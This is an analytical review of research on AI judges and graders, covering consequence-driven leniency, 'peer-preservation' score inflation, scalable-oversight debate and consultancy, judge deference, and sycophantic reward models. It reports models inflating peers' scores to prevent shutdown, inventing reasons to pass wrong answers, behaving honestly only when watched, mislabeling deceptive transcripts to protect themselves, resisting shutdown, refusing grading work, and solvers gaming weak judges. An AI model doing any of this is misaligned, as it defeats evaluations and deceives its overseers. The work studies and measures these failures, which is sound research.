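| DeepSeek-V3 | WildGuard | 43.3% | −2.7 | −3.3 | −4.0 |

Gupta and colleagues emphasize a 9.8-point fall in the share of borderline HarmBench answers that DeepSeek-R1-32B flagged, from 33.1% to 23.3%, or from about 50 answers out of 150 to about 35. The result tables show that this fall happened when the judge was told that high scores would lead to deployment, although *Context Over Content* attributes it in one passage to the threat of shutdown. With the threat of shutdown, the same judge flagged 30.8%.

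### Were the judges really more lenient?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that telling judges about consequences consistently makes them lenient. As their main evidence, they report that 58 of the 72 combinations of judge, kind of answer, notice and safety benchmark had a shift of zero or below. This count treats ties as leniency, and it differs slightly from their detailed tables, in which 46 combinations moved toward leniency, 10 did not move, and 16 moved toward strictness.

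A split of 46 to 16 would still be very unlikely by chance if the combinations were independent, but they aren't, because each baseline serves for three comparisons. If a judge happened to be a little strict in its baseline run, all three notices would seem to make it lenient. DeepSeek-R1-32B also ran with a setting that makes its verdicts vary somewhat from run to run. A second baseline run would have shown how much verdicts change when the prompt stays the same, but the total of 18,240 judgments is only enough for one.

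Most of the leniency came from HarmBench, where 30 of the 36 combinations moved toward leniency and three toward strictness, with an average shift of −2.7 points. On WildGuard, 16 moved toward leniency and 13 toward strictness, with an average shift of −0.5. The notice that produced the largest fall on HarmBench made the same judge slightly stricter on all four kinds of WildGuard answer. The paper's summary gives average shifts between −2.2 and −3.5 points for each judge and notice across the two benchmarks, but averaging the detailed results gives −0.3 to −2.6.

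The count excludes MT-Bench, where the results are mixed. DeepSeek-V3's flagging rate for borderline answers fell 12.5 points there when it was told that high scores would lead to deployment, a larger fall than on HarmBench. But all three judges flagged more refusals under every notice, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to protect the graded model.

A negative shift can also be an improvement. The notices reduced Qwen2.5-72B's false alarms on HarmBench, where it flagged 10% of correct answers as unsafe in the baseline and 7.3% with each notice. Of the 46 combinations that moved toward leniency, 21 involved correct answers or refusals, where fewer flags mean fewer mistakes. Nobody established which borderline answers deserved a flag, so a flag rate of 23.3% could be more accurate than 33.1%. Overtly harmful answers are the clearest test because a judge should flag nearly all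 of them. Their average shift on the two safety benchmarks was about −1.5 points.

So there is probably some leniency, but it is small and uneven. The judges are also older models, and it's unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 would react the same way.

### Did the judges care what happened to the model?

Even a reliable shift wouldn't prove that telling judges what would happen to the model caused it. Gupta and colleagues describe the change as one added sentence, but each notice has two sentences and opens with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". It first describes the evaluation, for instance as a critical safety audit, and then states the consequence. They didn't test a neutral notice, such as one saying that the evaluation happens monthly, so any official-sounding text might have changed where the judges drew the line between safe and unsafe.

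The team expected the deployment notice to make judges stricter, since releasing a dangerous model to millions of people would do more harm than releasing it to a few. They found the opposite, which they call the "deployment paradox", and suggest that training has taught models to avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. But leniency helps the graded model under all three notices, because it prevents retraining, prevents shutdown or earns a wide release. A judge that favored the graded model would be lenient in all three cases, and so would a judge that became more lenient in response to any added text. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it has no condition in which leniency would hurt the model.

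In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) used a design that solves this problem, though for a different task. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. In other runs, they swapped the two causes. The added text is almost identical in both versions, so a difference between the estimates must come from the consequence.

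The same design would work for judges. Suppose a judge flags 33% of borderline answers when it sees no notice. In half of the remaining runs, a notice says that models with low safety scores will be shut down. In the other half, it says that models with *high* scores will be shut down, perhaps because the developer has finished studying them. If the judge flags 28% under both notices, the notice itself made it more lenient. If it flags 28% under the first notice and 38% under the second, it is responding to what happens to the model.

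Most of the models that Betley and colleagues tested, including recent Claude models, shifted their estimates toward the good cause. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly said it was ignoring the bet while it revised its estimate from 54 million spots to 36 million, just below the 40 million threshold that triggered the good donation. Stated consequences can therefore bias models much stronger than the three judges. This makes Gupta and colleagues' explanation more plausible but doesn't show that it is correct for their data.

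#### No mention in the judge's reasoning

Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1-32B's written reasoning for signs that it was considering the consequences. They found none in 4,560 judgments and concluded that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias.

The search looked for words and phrases including "retrain", "shut down", "consequence" and "production". Some of these are common in discussions of harmful requests. A judge explaining why instructions for making a drug are unsafe could easily write "production" or "consequences" without considering the graded model, and the search would have counted it. Finding no matches in thousands of such texts is surprising, and may mean that the search did not work as intended. The team doesn't report testing it on reasoning that was known to mention the consequences. The result tables also account for only about 3,460 of the 4,560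 judgments.

If the zero is correct, the notice may have influenced the judge without appearing in its reasoning, as Gupta and colleagues believe. The judge may also have ignored the notice, in which case much of the shift is noise. Only a larger and more consistent effect would rule out that possibility.

### Grading a peer that faces shutdown

The judges in that experiment knew nothing about the models they graded. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) gave each grader a history with the model it graded and told it what would follow from an honest score. They use "peer-preservation" for a model's actions to protect another model from shutdown. One form is score inflation, in which the grader reports a better result than the work deserves.

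The scenarios take place at a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication of the study, describes two that involve scoring:

- The grader summarizes a year of financial data for its peer and assigns a grade from A to C under company guidelines. The data show steady losses, so the guidelines call for a C, which triggers the peer's shutdown.
- The grader scores 20 of the peer's answers against a benchmark. The company retires the peer if its score is below a threshold, and the researchers chose answers that fail.

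The grader reads about its past work with its peer in a company file, its standing instructions or a summary of its memories. It gets no instruction to protect the peer. A trust score out of 10 sums up the relationship: 9.5 for a cooperative peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one.

Potter and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, and three open models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7). All eight protected peers in some way, even peers they recognized as uncooperative, though they protected cooperative ones more often. The study's highest rate, 99%, is the maximum across several kinds of behavior, not a rate of score inflation. The most extreme figures in Kahn (2026), *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, come from behavior other than grading.

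Rates of score inflation are adjusted by subtracting a baseline error rate. If a grader passes a failing peer in 30 of 50 runs and makes the same error in 5 of 50 baseline runs, the adjusted rate is 60 − 10 = 50 percentage points. The subtraction removes ordinary grading errors, since some models can't grade reliably even when nothing is at stake.

#### What the replication found

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the experiments with five of the eight models. The graders again biased their evaluations in favor of their peers whatever the relationship, and more so for cooperative peers. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 percentage points. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, so Google may have altered the model in the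 meantime. The replication supports the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

It also included runs in which the graded worker was a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the graders were not significantly more protective of an AI peer than of a person. With 50 runs per condition, two rates near one half can differ by almost 20 points without the difference being significant. The comparison would probably have revealed a strong preference for AI peers, but it could have missed a moderate one.

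#### Graders that thought nobody was watching

Potter and colleagues also checked whether graders behaved differently when they believed they were unobserved. Kahn reports that in some cases a grader scored its peer accurately when it thought people were monitoring it and inflated the scores when it thought they weren't. This is more worrying than a constant bias because a developer who checks the grader openly would see only accurate scores.

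The size of this difference varied with the model and its training. In the replication, the adjusted rate at which OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, behaved honestly only under monitoring rose from 0.7 points after the first stage of its instruction training to 5.0 points in its final version. This result comes from a single model.

The monitored condition told the grader that someone was watching and that the grader itself would be retrained or replaced if it disobeyed. Some of the honesty under monitoring may therefore come from the threat rather than from being observed. Separating the two effects would require a condition in which people watch the grader but do not threaten it.

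### Why would a judge protect another model?

Dawn Song, who led the study by Potter and colleagues, told Kahn that her team does not know what causes the behavior. The team lists several possible causes, and the evidence supports some better than others.

Developers train models not to hurt people, and graders may protect other models because they extend this aversion to shutting down software. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, quotes the team as suggesting "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". This fits the similar treatment of AI peers and human employees. It also fits the behavior of Claude Haiku 4.5, which often openly refused to do work that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called it "unethical" and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. Kahn notes that Anthropic's constitution tells Claude that the company will try to preserve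 the weights of retired models, which might suggest to Claude that deleting a model is serious. However, shutdown is equally bad for a friendly peer and an unfriendly one, so aversion to harm doesn't explain why a good relationship makes graders more protective.

Models may be imitating human loyalty, since people often go easy on colleagues they like and models learn from text written by people. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai said in *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (Axios, 2026) that he would expect such behavior from models trained on human data. This explanation fits the grading results best because it accounts for both the effect of the relationship and the protection of human employees. But human writing contains strict examiners as well as loyal friends, and the explanation doesn't predict which a model will imitate in a new situation.

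The scenarios resemble short stories, and the models may have continued them the way such stories usually go. A trusted partner is about to be shut down, the evidence is against it, and the main character holds the only vote. Some critics told Axios that the results may reflect the structure of the experiment, and that models may have recognized the simulation. Earlier Google DeepMind research, which Kahn describes, gives this some support. In that research, models' scheming to avoid their own shutdown almost disappeared when the prompt stopped stressing the importance of their goal. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such language, but a trust score of 9.5 could be a strong cue of a different kind.

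Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily stop the behavior. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models decisions about themselves or related systems, such as whether to accept a shutdown. Of the three models whose reasoning the researchers could read, two described almost every scenario as a test and still resisted what they had been asked to do. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation reduced resistance only from 68% to 60%. These results don't refute the role-play explanation, since the models may have been playing along, but they show that the behavior doesn't depend on the model believing the scenario is real. A grader in a real company could encounter the same cues, for example in old messages that praise the model it is grading.

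The most alarming possibility, that models have a goal of protecting other models, has the least support. A model with a special loyalty to AI systems should protect them more than it protects people, and the replication found no significant sign of that. In one *SurvAIval* experiment, an agent labeled transcripts as honest or deceptive to train a deception detector. It mislabeled deceptive transcripts in 21% of cases when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% when it would monitor a peer agent or a human employee. The agents were protecting themselves, if anyone, and did not favor another AI over a person. In another pair of scenarios, agents resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent (51%), which suggests that some resistance has little to do with anyone's survival.

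Potter doesn't defend the loyalty explanation either. She wrote in a reply quoted by Axios that the name peer-preservation describes "the outcome" and is "not claiming an intrinsic motive". Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thinks even the framing is too human. He told Wired that the more robust view is that "models are just doing weird things".

A single explanation may not cover every model. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave four models decisions about shutdown. Some overrode the decision, some refused on moral grounds and some complied. The presence of a peer also changed how models treated themselves. GPT-4o protected itself in 1% of runs without a peer and in 43% with one. Yang did not measure whether models inflated scores, but such a large change from one detail of the setting suggests that these models react to the situation more than they pursue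 a fixed goal.

None of these explanations easily fits the judges in *Context Over Content*. Those judges had no partner, no shared history and no story, and their verdicts shifted about as much for a promise of deployment as for a threat of shutdown. A general reaction to the added text explains that pattern at least as well as concern for the model does.

### Is this collusion?

A judge colludes only if it knowingly covers for the model it grades. Gupta and colleagues call the shift "evaluation faking", but they found no evidence that a judge knew the right verdict and gave another. If a judge's reasoning never mentions the consequence, it is not evidence of intent.

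Some of the runs by Potter and colleagues appear to meet the definition. The graders had clear scoring rules and a scratch pad that they were told nobody would monitor. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash weighed reporting accurate scores against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and reasoned that this would lift its peer above the shutdown threshold. A grader that does this has identified the correct score and reports a different one, whatever the reason. Scores that are honest only under monitoring are further evidence, though weaker, because of the added threat to the grader.

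This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what caused its decision. The collusion was one-sided, since the graded model took no part in it. Claude Haiku 4.5's open refusals fall outside the definition because the company knew it hadn't received a grade.

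## AI judges facing a confident expert or an objection

The judges in the shutdown experiments had a reason to be lenient that was unrelated to the work. A graded model can also influence its judge directly, by arguing for its answer or objecting to the verdict. If the model knows more than the judge, the judge may be unable to check the argument and has to decide how much to trust the model. The judge defers if it trusts the model more than the evidence supports. Much of the research on this is about scalable oversight, methods that let a weaker person or model supervise a stronger one.

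### Consultancy and debate

In consultancy, one expert model argues for an answer to a question, and a weaker judge decides whether to accept it. In debate, two expert models argue for opposing answers, and the judge chooses between them.

A judge's score in consultancy depends heavily on who picks the expert's answer. In assigned consultancy, researchers tell the expert which answer to defend and make it the wrong one half the time. A judge that always agrees with the expert then scores 50%. In open consultancy, the expert defends whichever answer it prefers. If it is right 80% of the time, the judge that always agrees scores 80%. In general,

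accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*),

where *p* is how often the expert argues for the right answer, *a* is how often the judge agrees with it when it is right, and *b* is how often the judge agrees when it is wrong. Here are three invented judges:

| Judge | Agrees with a right expert | Agrees with a wrong expert | Accuracy, assigned | Accuracy, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 50% | 80% |
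| Catches some errors | 90% | 60% | 65% | 80% |
| Catches most errors | 90% | 30% | 80% | 86% |

In open consultancy, the first two judges are equally accurate. The second catches 40% of the expert's errors but rejects enough right answers to cancel the gain. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of deference, and comparing *a* with *b* is better. Assigned consultancy reveals deference, but it exaggerates how much deference would lower accuracy with a typical model, which is right more than half the time.

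### The experiments of 2024

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the experts could read. A tool marked quotations that came from the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. AI judges answered 48% of questions correctly without help, 54% with assigned consultancy and 76% with debate. Human judges scored 60%, 78% and 88%.

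The team then made the experts more persuasive, for instance by having them write up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. When the expert is wrong half the time, the formula above becomes

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (*a* − *b*),

so persuasiveness does harm only if it helps wrong consultants more than right ones. Suppose judges agree with 80% of right consultants and 60% of wrong ones, for an accuracy of 60%. If better arguments raise these figures to 90% and 80%, accuracy falls to 55%. Judges already believe right consultants more often, which leaves them less room to improve. A consultant that always won would leave the judge at 50%, so some of the decline comes from the design of the test.

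*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all of them, though the team acknowledged that beating consultancy is a low bar. Debate clearly beat the judge's unaided answers only when the experts had an article that the judge couldn't see.

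They also tested open consultancy, in which judges were equally convinced whether the expert had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In the terms used above, *a* equaled *b*, so the judges added nothing to the expert's accuracy. They couldn't use the arguments to tell right from wrong, but this result doesn't show whether the expert's confidence impressed them or the questions were too hard for them. When an opponent argued the other side, judges did slightly worse if the expert was right and much better if it was wrong.

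### Checking a critic or taking its word

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy rather than with the easier assigned version. An expert solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In debate, a second copy of the expert acted as a critic and said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then marked the solution correct or incorrect, and the researchers checked the verdict automatically.

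The team scored judges by macro-F1 because plain accuracy would reward a judge for always agreeing. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect",

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If an expert gets 80 of 100 problems right, a judge that always agrees has an F1 of 160 ÷ 180 = 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". Its macro-F1 is only 0.44, despite an accuracy of 80%.

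The team also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself:

| Expert | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
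| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic clearly helped in the first three pairs, although a simpler prompt halved the gain for Qwen3.5-122B to 7.3 points. In these pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. On code, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same gain, so the benefit didn't come just from having more to read. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique was enough.

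Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge treats the critic's objections as claims to check rather than testimony to summarize. Both conditions failed in the last two pairs, so the experiment can't show which one mattered more. The drop from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss-20B is still a concern because it means the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic to read.

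Deference to the critic is hard to rule out in the successful pairs, because those judges ended up within three points of the critic's score, as they would have if they had copied its verdicts. Their high rates of checking suggest that they didn't copy them, though a judge can write out a check and still rely on the critic's conclusion.

### Letting the experts settle it

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues let the experts change their answers. They used 620 cases in which two experts gave different answers to a difficult question and exactly one answer was right. In each turn, the experts looked for the specific premise or step behind their disagreement. Each then kept its answer or adopted the other's. The judge read the discussion once the experts had agreed or taken five turns.

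Judges averaged 62.1% with this method and 49.2% with debate, in which the experts had to keep defending their first answers. They scored 57.0% after reading two independent arguments and 19.6% on their own.

The experts nearly always reached agreement, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the result depended much more on the experts than on the judge. On one set of questions, two judges scored 68.3% and 52.0% with debate but 64.7% each with disagreement resolution. This explains why disagreement resolution suited weak judges, while judges that can follow a debate can do worse by accepting whatever the experts agree on. In a comparison of three levels of judge, the weakest gained 6.3 points over debate, while the other two lost 3.7 and 2.8.

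The method also did slightly worse than the simple rule of always trusting the better expert in each pair, which would have scored 64.6%. On the hardest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 started with the right answer 63.6% of the time, but after it discussed them with GPT-4o, the two judges scored only 38.6% and 37.5%. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are trying to find the truth. A judge that accepts any consensus offers almost no protection if the experts share an error or a reason to mislead it.

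### Judges that already have an opinion

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges for an answer before and after a debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or merely supported exploratory research.

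Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With assigned consultancy, it slipped from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The results for AI judges were mixed:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
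| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. The study's title is too sweeping, since GPT-5.2 did correct its judgments. All the AI judges in the table except Gemma also finished well ahead of the people.

In other runs, the prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4 a correct or mistaken general view of the topic before it judged. With the mistaken view, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after a debate but rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy. With the correct view, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% after a debate but fell from 92% to 75% after consultancy. So a lone consultant could move the judge in either direction, while a debate left it more attached to its starting view. In a debate, the judge hears both sides and can always find arguments for what it already believes. But the prompt asked the judge both to answer from its assigned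 perspective and to revise that perspective if it heard strong reasons, so it may partly have been playing a role.

### Why the results differ

Debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The judges in the study by Khan and colleagues hadn't read the story, so every verified quotation was new evidence. Most of the AI judges in the study by Carro and colleagues already knew the subject. If a judge starts with 85 right answers out of 100, a debate that corrects a third of the errors but overturns 6% of the right answers produces no net gain.

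The judge also has to be capable enough to follow the arguments, but not so capable that it doesn't need them. In the experiments on disagreement resolution, the weakest judges did badly with debate, and critics didn't help judges that could spot errors as well as the critics could. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 was too close in ability to the debaters and that the small open models were too far below them. That can't fully explain their results, because GPT-5.2 is stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 and still benefited.

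How much a judge can learn from a disagreement depends on the rules of the exchange. When researchers assign opposing answers, the experts disagree about every question, so the fact that they disagree gives the judge no information. The critic in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues was free to agree, so an objection was itself a warning. Debate also looks better when compared with a consultant who has to defend a wrong answer half the time than with one who can choose which answer to defend.

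### Agents that conform to one another

Conformity means adopting other agents' view because they hold it, which makes it a form of deference to a group. The results on disagreement resolution show how readily experts switched sides. For each expert, Jiang and colleagues report how often it kept or dropped a right or wrong answer while the two still disagreed. Their figures imply the following rates per turn:

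| Expert | Dropped a right answer | Dropped a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o switched to the answer of its partner, Claude, almost every time, whether its own answer was right or wrong. An expert following the evidence would drop wrong answers much more often than right ones. Claude was right more often than GPT-4o, so switching tended to improve GPT-4o's answers, but GPT-4o's agreement gave the judge almost no extra evidence that Claude was right.

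Carro and colleagues also found that judges conform to one another. They had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discuss it, with some copies prompted with the correct view and others with the mistaken one. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, minority judges changed their answer 54% of the time and majority judges 5%, and the group's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

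The majority was often persuasive even when it was wrong. When consensus was not required, lone judges with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while lone judges with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. The judges who were right had reported higher confidence. However, the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant after the team controlled for all the judges' confidence, and judges may simply have held the mistaken view more firmly.

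A majority vote is good evidence when the judges are independent, but copies of one model that have read the same debate are far from independent. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, and judges in the minority were more likely to correct a wrong answer (28%) than to abandon a right one (11%). The judges in these panels were also assigned different personal backgrounds, so the benefit may not come only from using different models.

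### Giving way to an objection

A judge can also encounter an objection after giving its verdict. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), Kim and Khashabi tested whether the timing matters. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers selected cases where another model disagreed, so that the first answer was right about half the time. They presented the other model's reasoning in two ways: as a follow-up message from the user, and in a fresh prompt that showed both answers side by side and asked which was more accurate.

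Models accepted the other answer 56% of the time as a follow-up and 44% of the time side by side. These are the rates at which five of the eight gave up an answer that was right:

| Model | Follow-up message | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% |

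Of the eight models, only GPT-4o mini gave way more often in the side-by-side version. Both versions contained the same reasoning, so the reasoning can't explain the difference in results.

Follow-up messages also led models to correct more of their wrong answers, which offset much of the damage. Kim and Khashabi subtract the share of right answers that models gave up from the share of wrong answers that they corrected. The difference was 24.6 points for side-by-side presentation and 21.1 points for follow-ups. Since about half the original answers were right, accuracy rose by about half of each figure, or roughly 12 and 11 points.

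The wording of an objection often mattered more than its reasons. A neutrally presented alternative answer with no reasoning changed the model's answer 24% of the time. The blunt message "The answer should be C" did so 84.5% of the time, compared with 56% for a full argument, and made models abandon three quarters of their correct answers. Some models may have treated it as an instruction to follow rather than a claim to evaluate. The neutral version also included a request to consider the earlier analysis, which the blunt one did not. Still, in a sample of arguments rated by an independent judge, models tended to change their answers when the objection was better reasoned than their own answer.

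This seems to conflict with the finding by Khullar and colleagues that models are too generous to work in their own earlier turns. But in that experiment the user asked for a rating without expressing an opinion, while here the user disagreed. A model may defend its earlier work until someone challenges it, then give it up too easily. A complaint from a graded model could therefore influence an AI grader more as a reply to the verdict than as one of two arguments in a new conversation.

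### Reasonable trust, deference and confirmation bias

Agreeing with a better-informed expert is often the right decision. Suppose a judge knows that an expert is right a fraction *r* of the time on questions with two possible answers. If the two make their mistakes independently, the judge should use the rule

new odds of the expert's answer = judge's own odds × *r* ÷ (1 − *r*).

If an expert is right 75% of the time, its answer should triple a judge's odds that the answer is correct. A judge that gave the expert's answer a 45% chance should raise it to 71% and change its verdict, while one that gave it a 10% chance should raise it only to 25% and keep its verdict. A judge that moves further than this without a good argument is deferring. If the judge and the expert tend to make the same mistakes, the expert's agreement is weaker evidence than this calculation assumes.

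In the first experiment of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 human judges answered questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, then chatted with a model. They knew the model was right most of the time, and its actual accuracy was 75%. The probability they gave to its answer rose from 53% to 81%. Bayes' rule would have taken someone who knew the exact accuracy to 77%, so their trust was close to reasonable on average. They also learned something from the conversations, moving toward the model's answer about twice as far on the log-odds scale when it was right as when it was wrong. Yet their final accuracy was 71%, lower than the 75% they would have reached by always agreeing with the model.

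A second experiment separated trust from confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favor existing beliefs. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers stated their confidence before they saw GPT-4's answer, after they read it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. The change after reading the answer reflects how far they trusted the model, and the change after the research reflects how they handled new evidence. New evidence should on average lower confidence in a wrong answer, but their confidence rose after the research even when GPT-4 was wrong.

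Recchia and colleagues suggest that people counted support for any part of an answer as support for its conclusion. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and the two options differed only in the verb. A person who confirmed that GPT-4 had translated "at the funeral" correctly might trust its choice of verb more, even though both options included that phrase. Misleading information online is another possible cause. Ten people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers scored about the same overall, but that group is too small to settle the question.

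AI judges may show both deference and confirmation bias. Claude Sonnet 4 moved toward a lone consultant's view whether the consultant was right or wrong, as a deferential judge would. When the prompt had given it a mistaken view, it became less accurate after hearing both sides, which is consistent with confirmation bias. Asking an AI judge for its confidence at the same three points would show more directly where an error comes from.

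Deference can look like good oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model outperformed both the model and their own unaided answers. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that on factual questions, people who had longer conversations were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

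That strategy can work well without any checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-choice questions and guesses on the other 60, for a score of about 70. A model gets 75% right, with its errors spread evenly across the questions. If the person defers to the model on the 60, they score 40 + 45 = 85. But if the model improves until it is wrong only about things the person doesn't know either, the person who defers will score no higher than the model alone.

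### Training the expert and the critic

All these experiments used experts whose training was finished. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems and based its reward on the verdicts of a weaker judge, which stayed the same throughout. In some runs, the same model also learned to act as a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes accepted it, for example, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

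Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct. An extra round of rebuttal also helped when they made the judge even weaker, although rebuttals had made no difference in the experiments without training.

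The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for longer arguments. In early runs with no length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors.

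## Models trained against graders that reward agreement and praise

The critic in that experiment wrote longer and longer arguments because its judge rewarded length. Similarly, a model trained against a judge or reward model that favors agreement or praise learns to agree or praise more.

### Do reward models prefer agreement?

Researchers first studied this problem in reward models trained largely on human feedback. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on people's judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harm. They collected 266 misconceptions, wrote a user message stating each one, and had the reward model score different replies. It scored a reply that convincingly agreed with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time.

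That comparison favored the agreeing reply, which was the best of 4,096 attempts as ranked by another reward model, while the plain correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher than the agreeing reply. The agreeing reply still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

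The team also prompted a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 replies to each misconception, and used the reward model to select the best one. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies failed to correct the user. A perfect selector, which always picks a truthful reply if there is one, would have failed about 25% of the time. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model did not select a truthful reply even though one was available.

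AI judges may favor flattery more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" A model rewrote an answer to each question to agree with and compliment the user, then rewrote that version to be neutral. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, and they differed mainly in flattery. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

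People were split roughly evenly, and four reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but often for different questions. The models' choices differed from the majority's on 40.6% of the pairs. Random choices would have differed on about 50%, so the models had learned little about when people welcome flattery.

### Praise without agreement

The rewritten answers in that study combined agreement with compliments, but a model can tell someone they are wrong and still call the question brilliant. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured praise of the user separately. They count praise as excessive only if it goes beyond what the user's contribution deserves:

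excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted).

How much praise a contribution warrants depends on how good it is compared with what one would expect from the person who made it. Warm praise for solving a simple sum may suit a five-year-old but not an engineer.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 12.0% of its responses, GPT-5.4 in 15.1%, Qwen3 30B in 29.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. The rate depended heavily on the subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 41.9% in moral reasoning, 1.3% in economics and 0.3% in chemistry.

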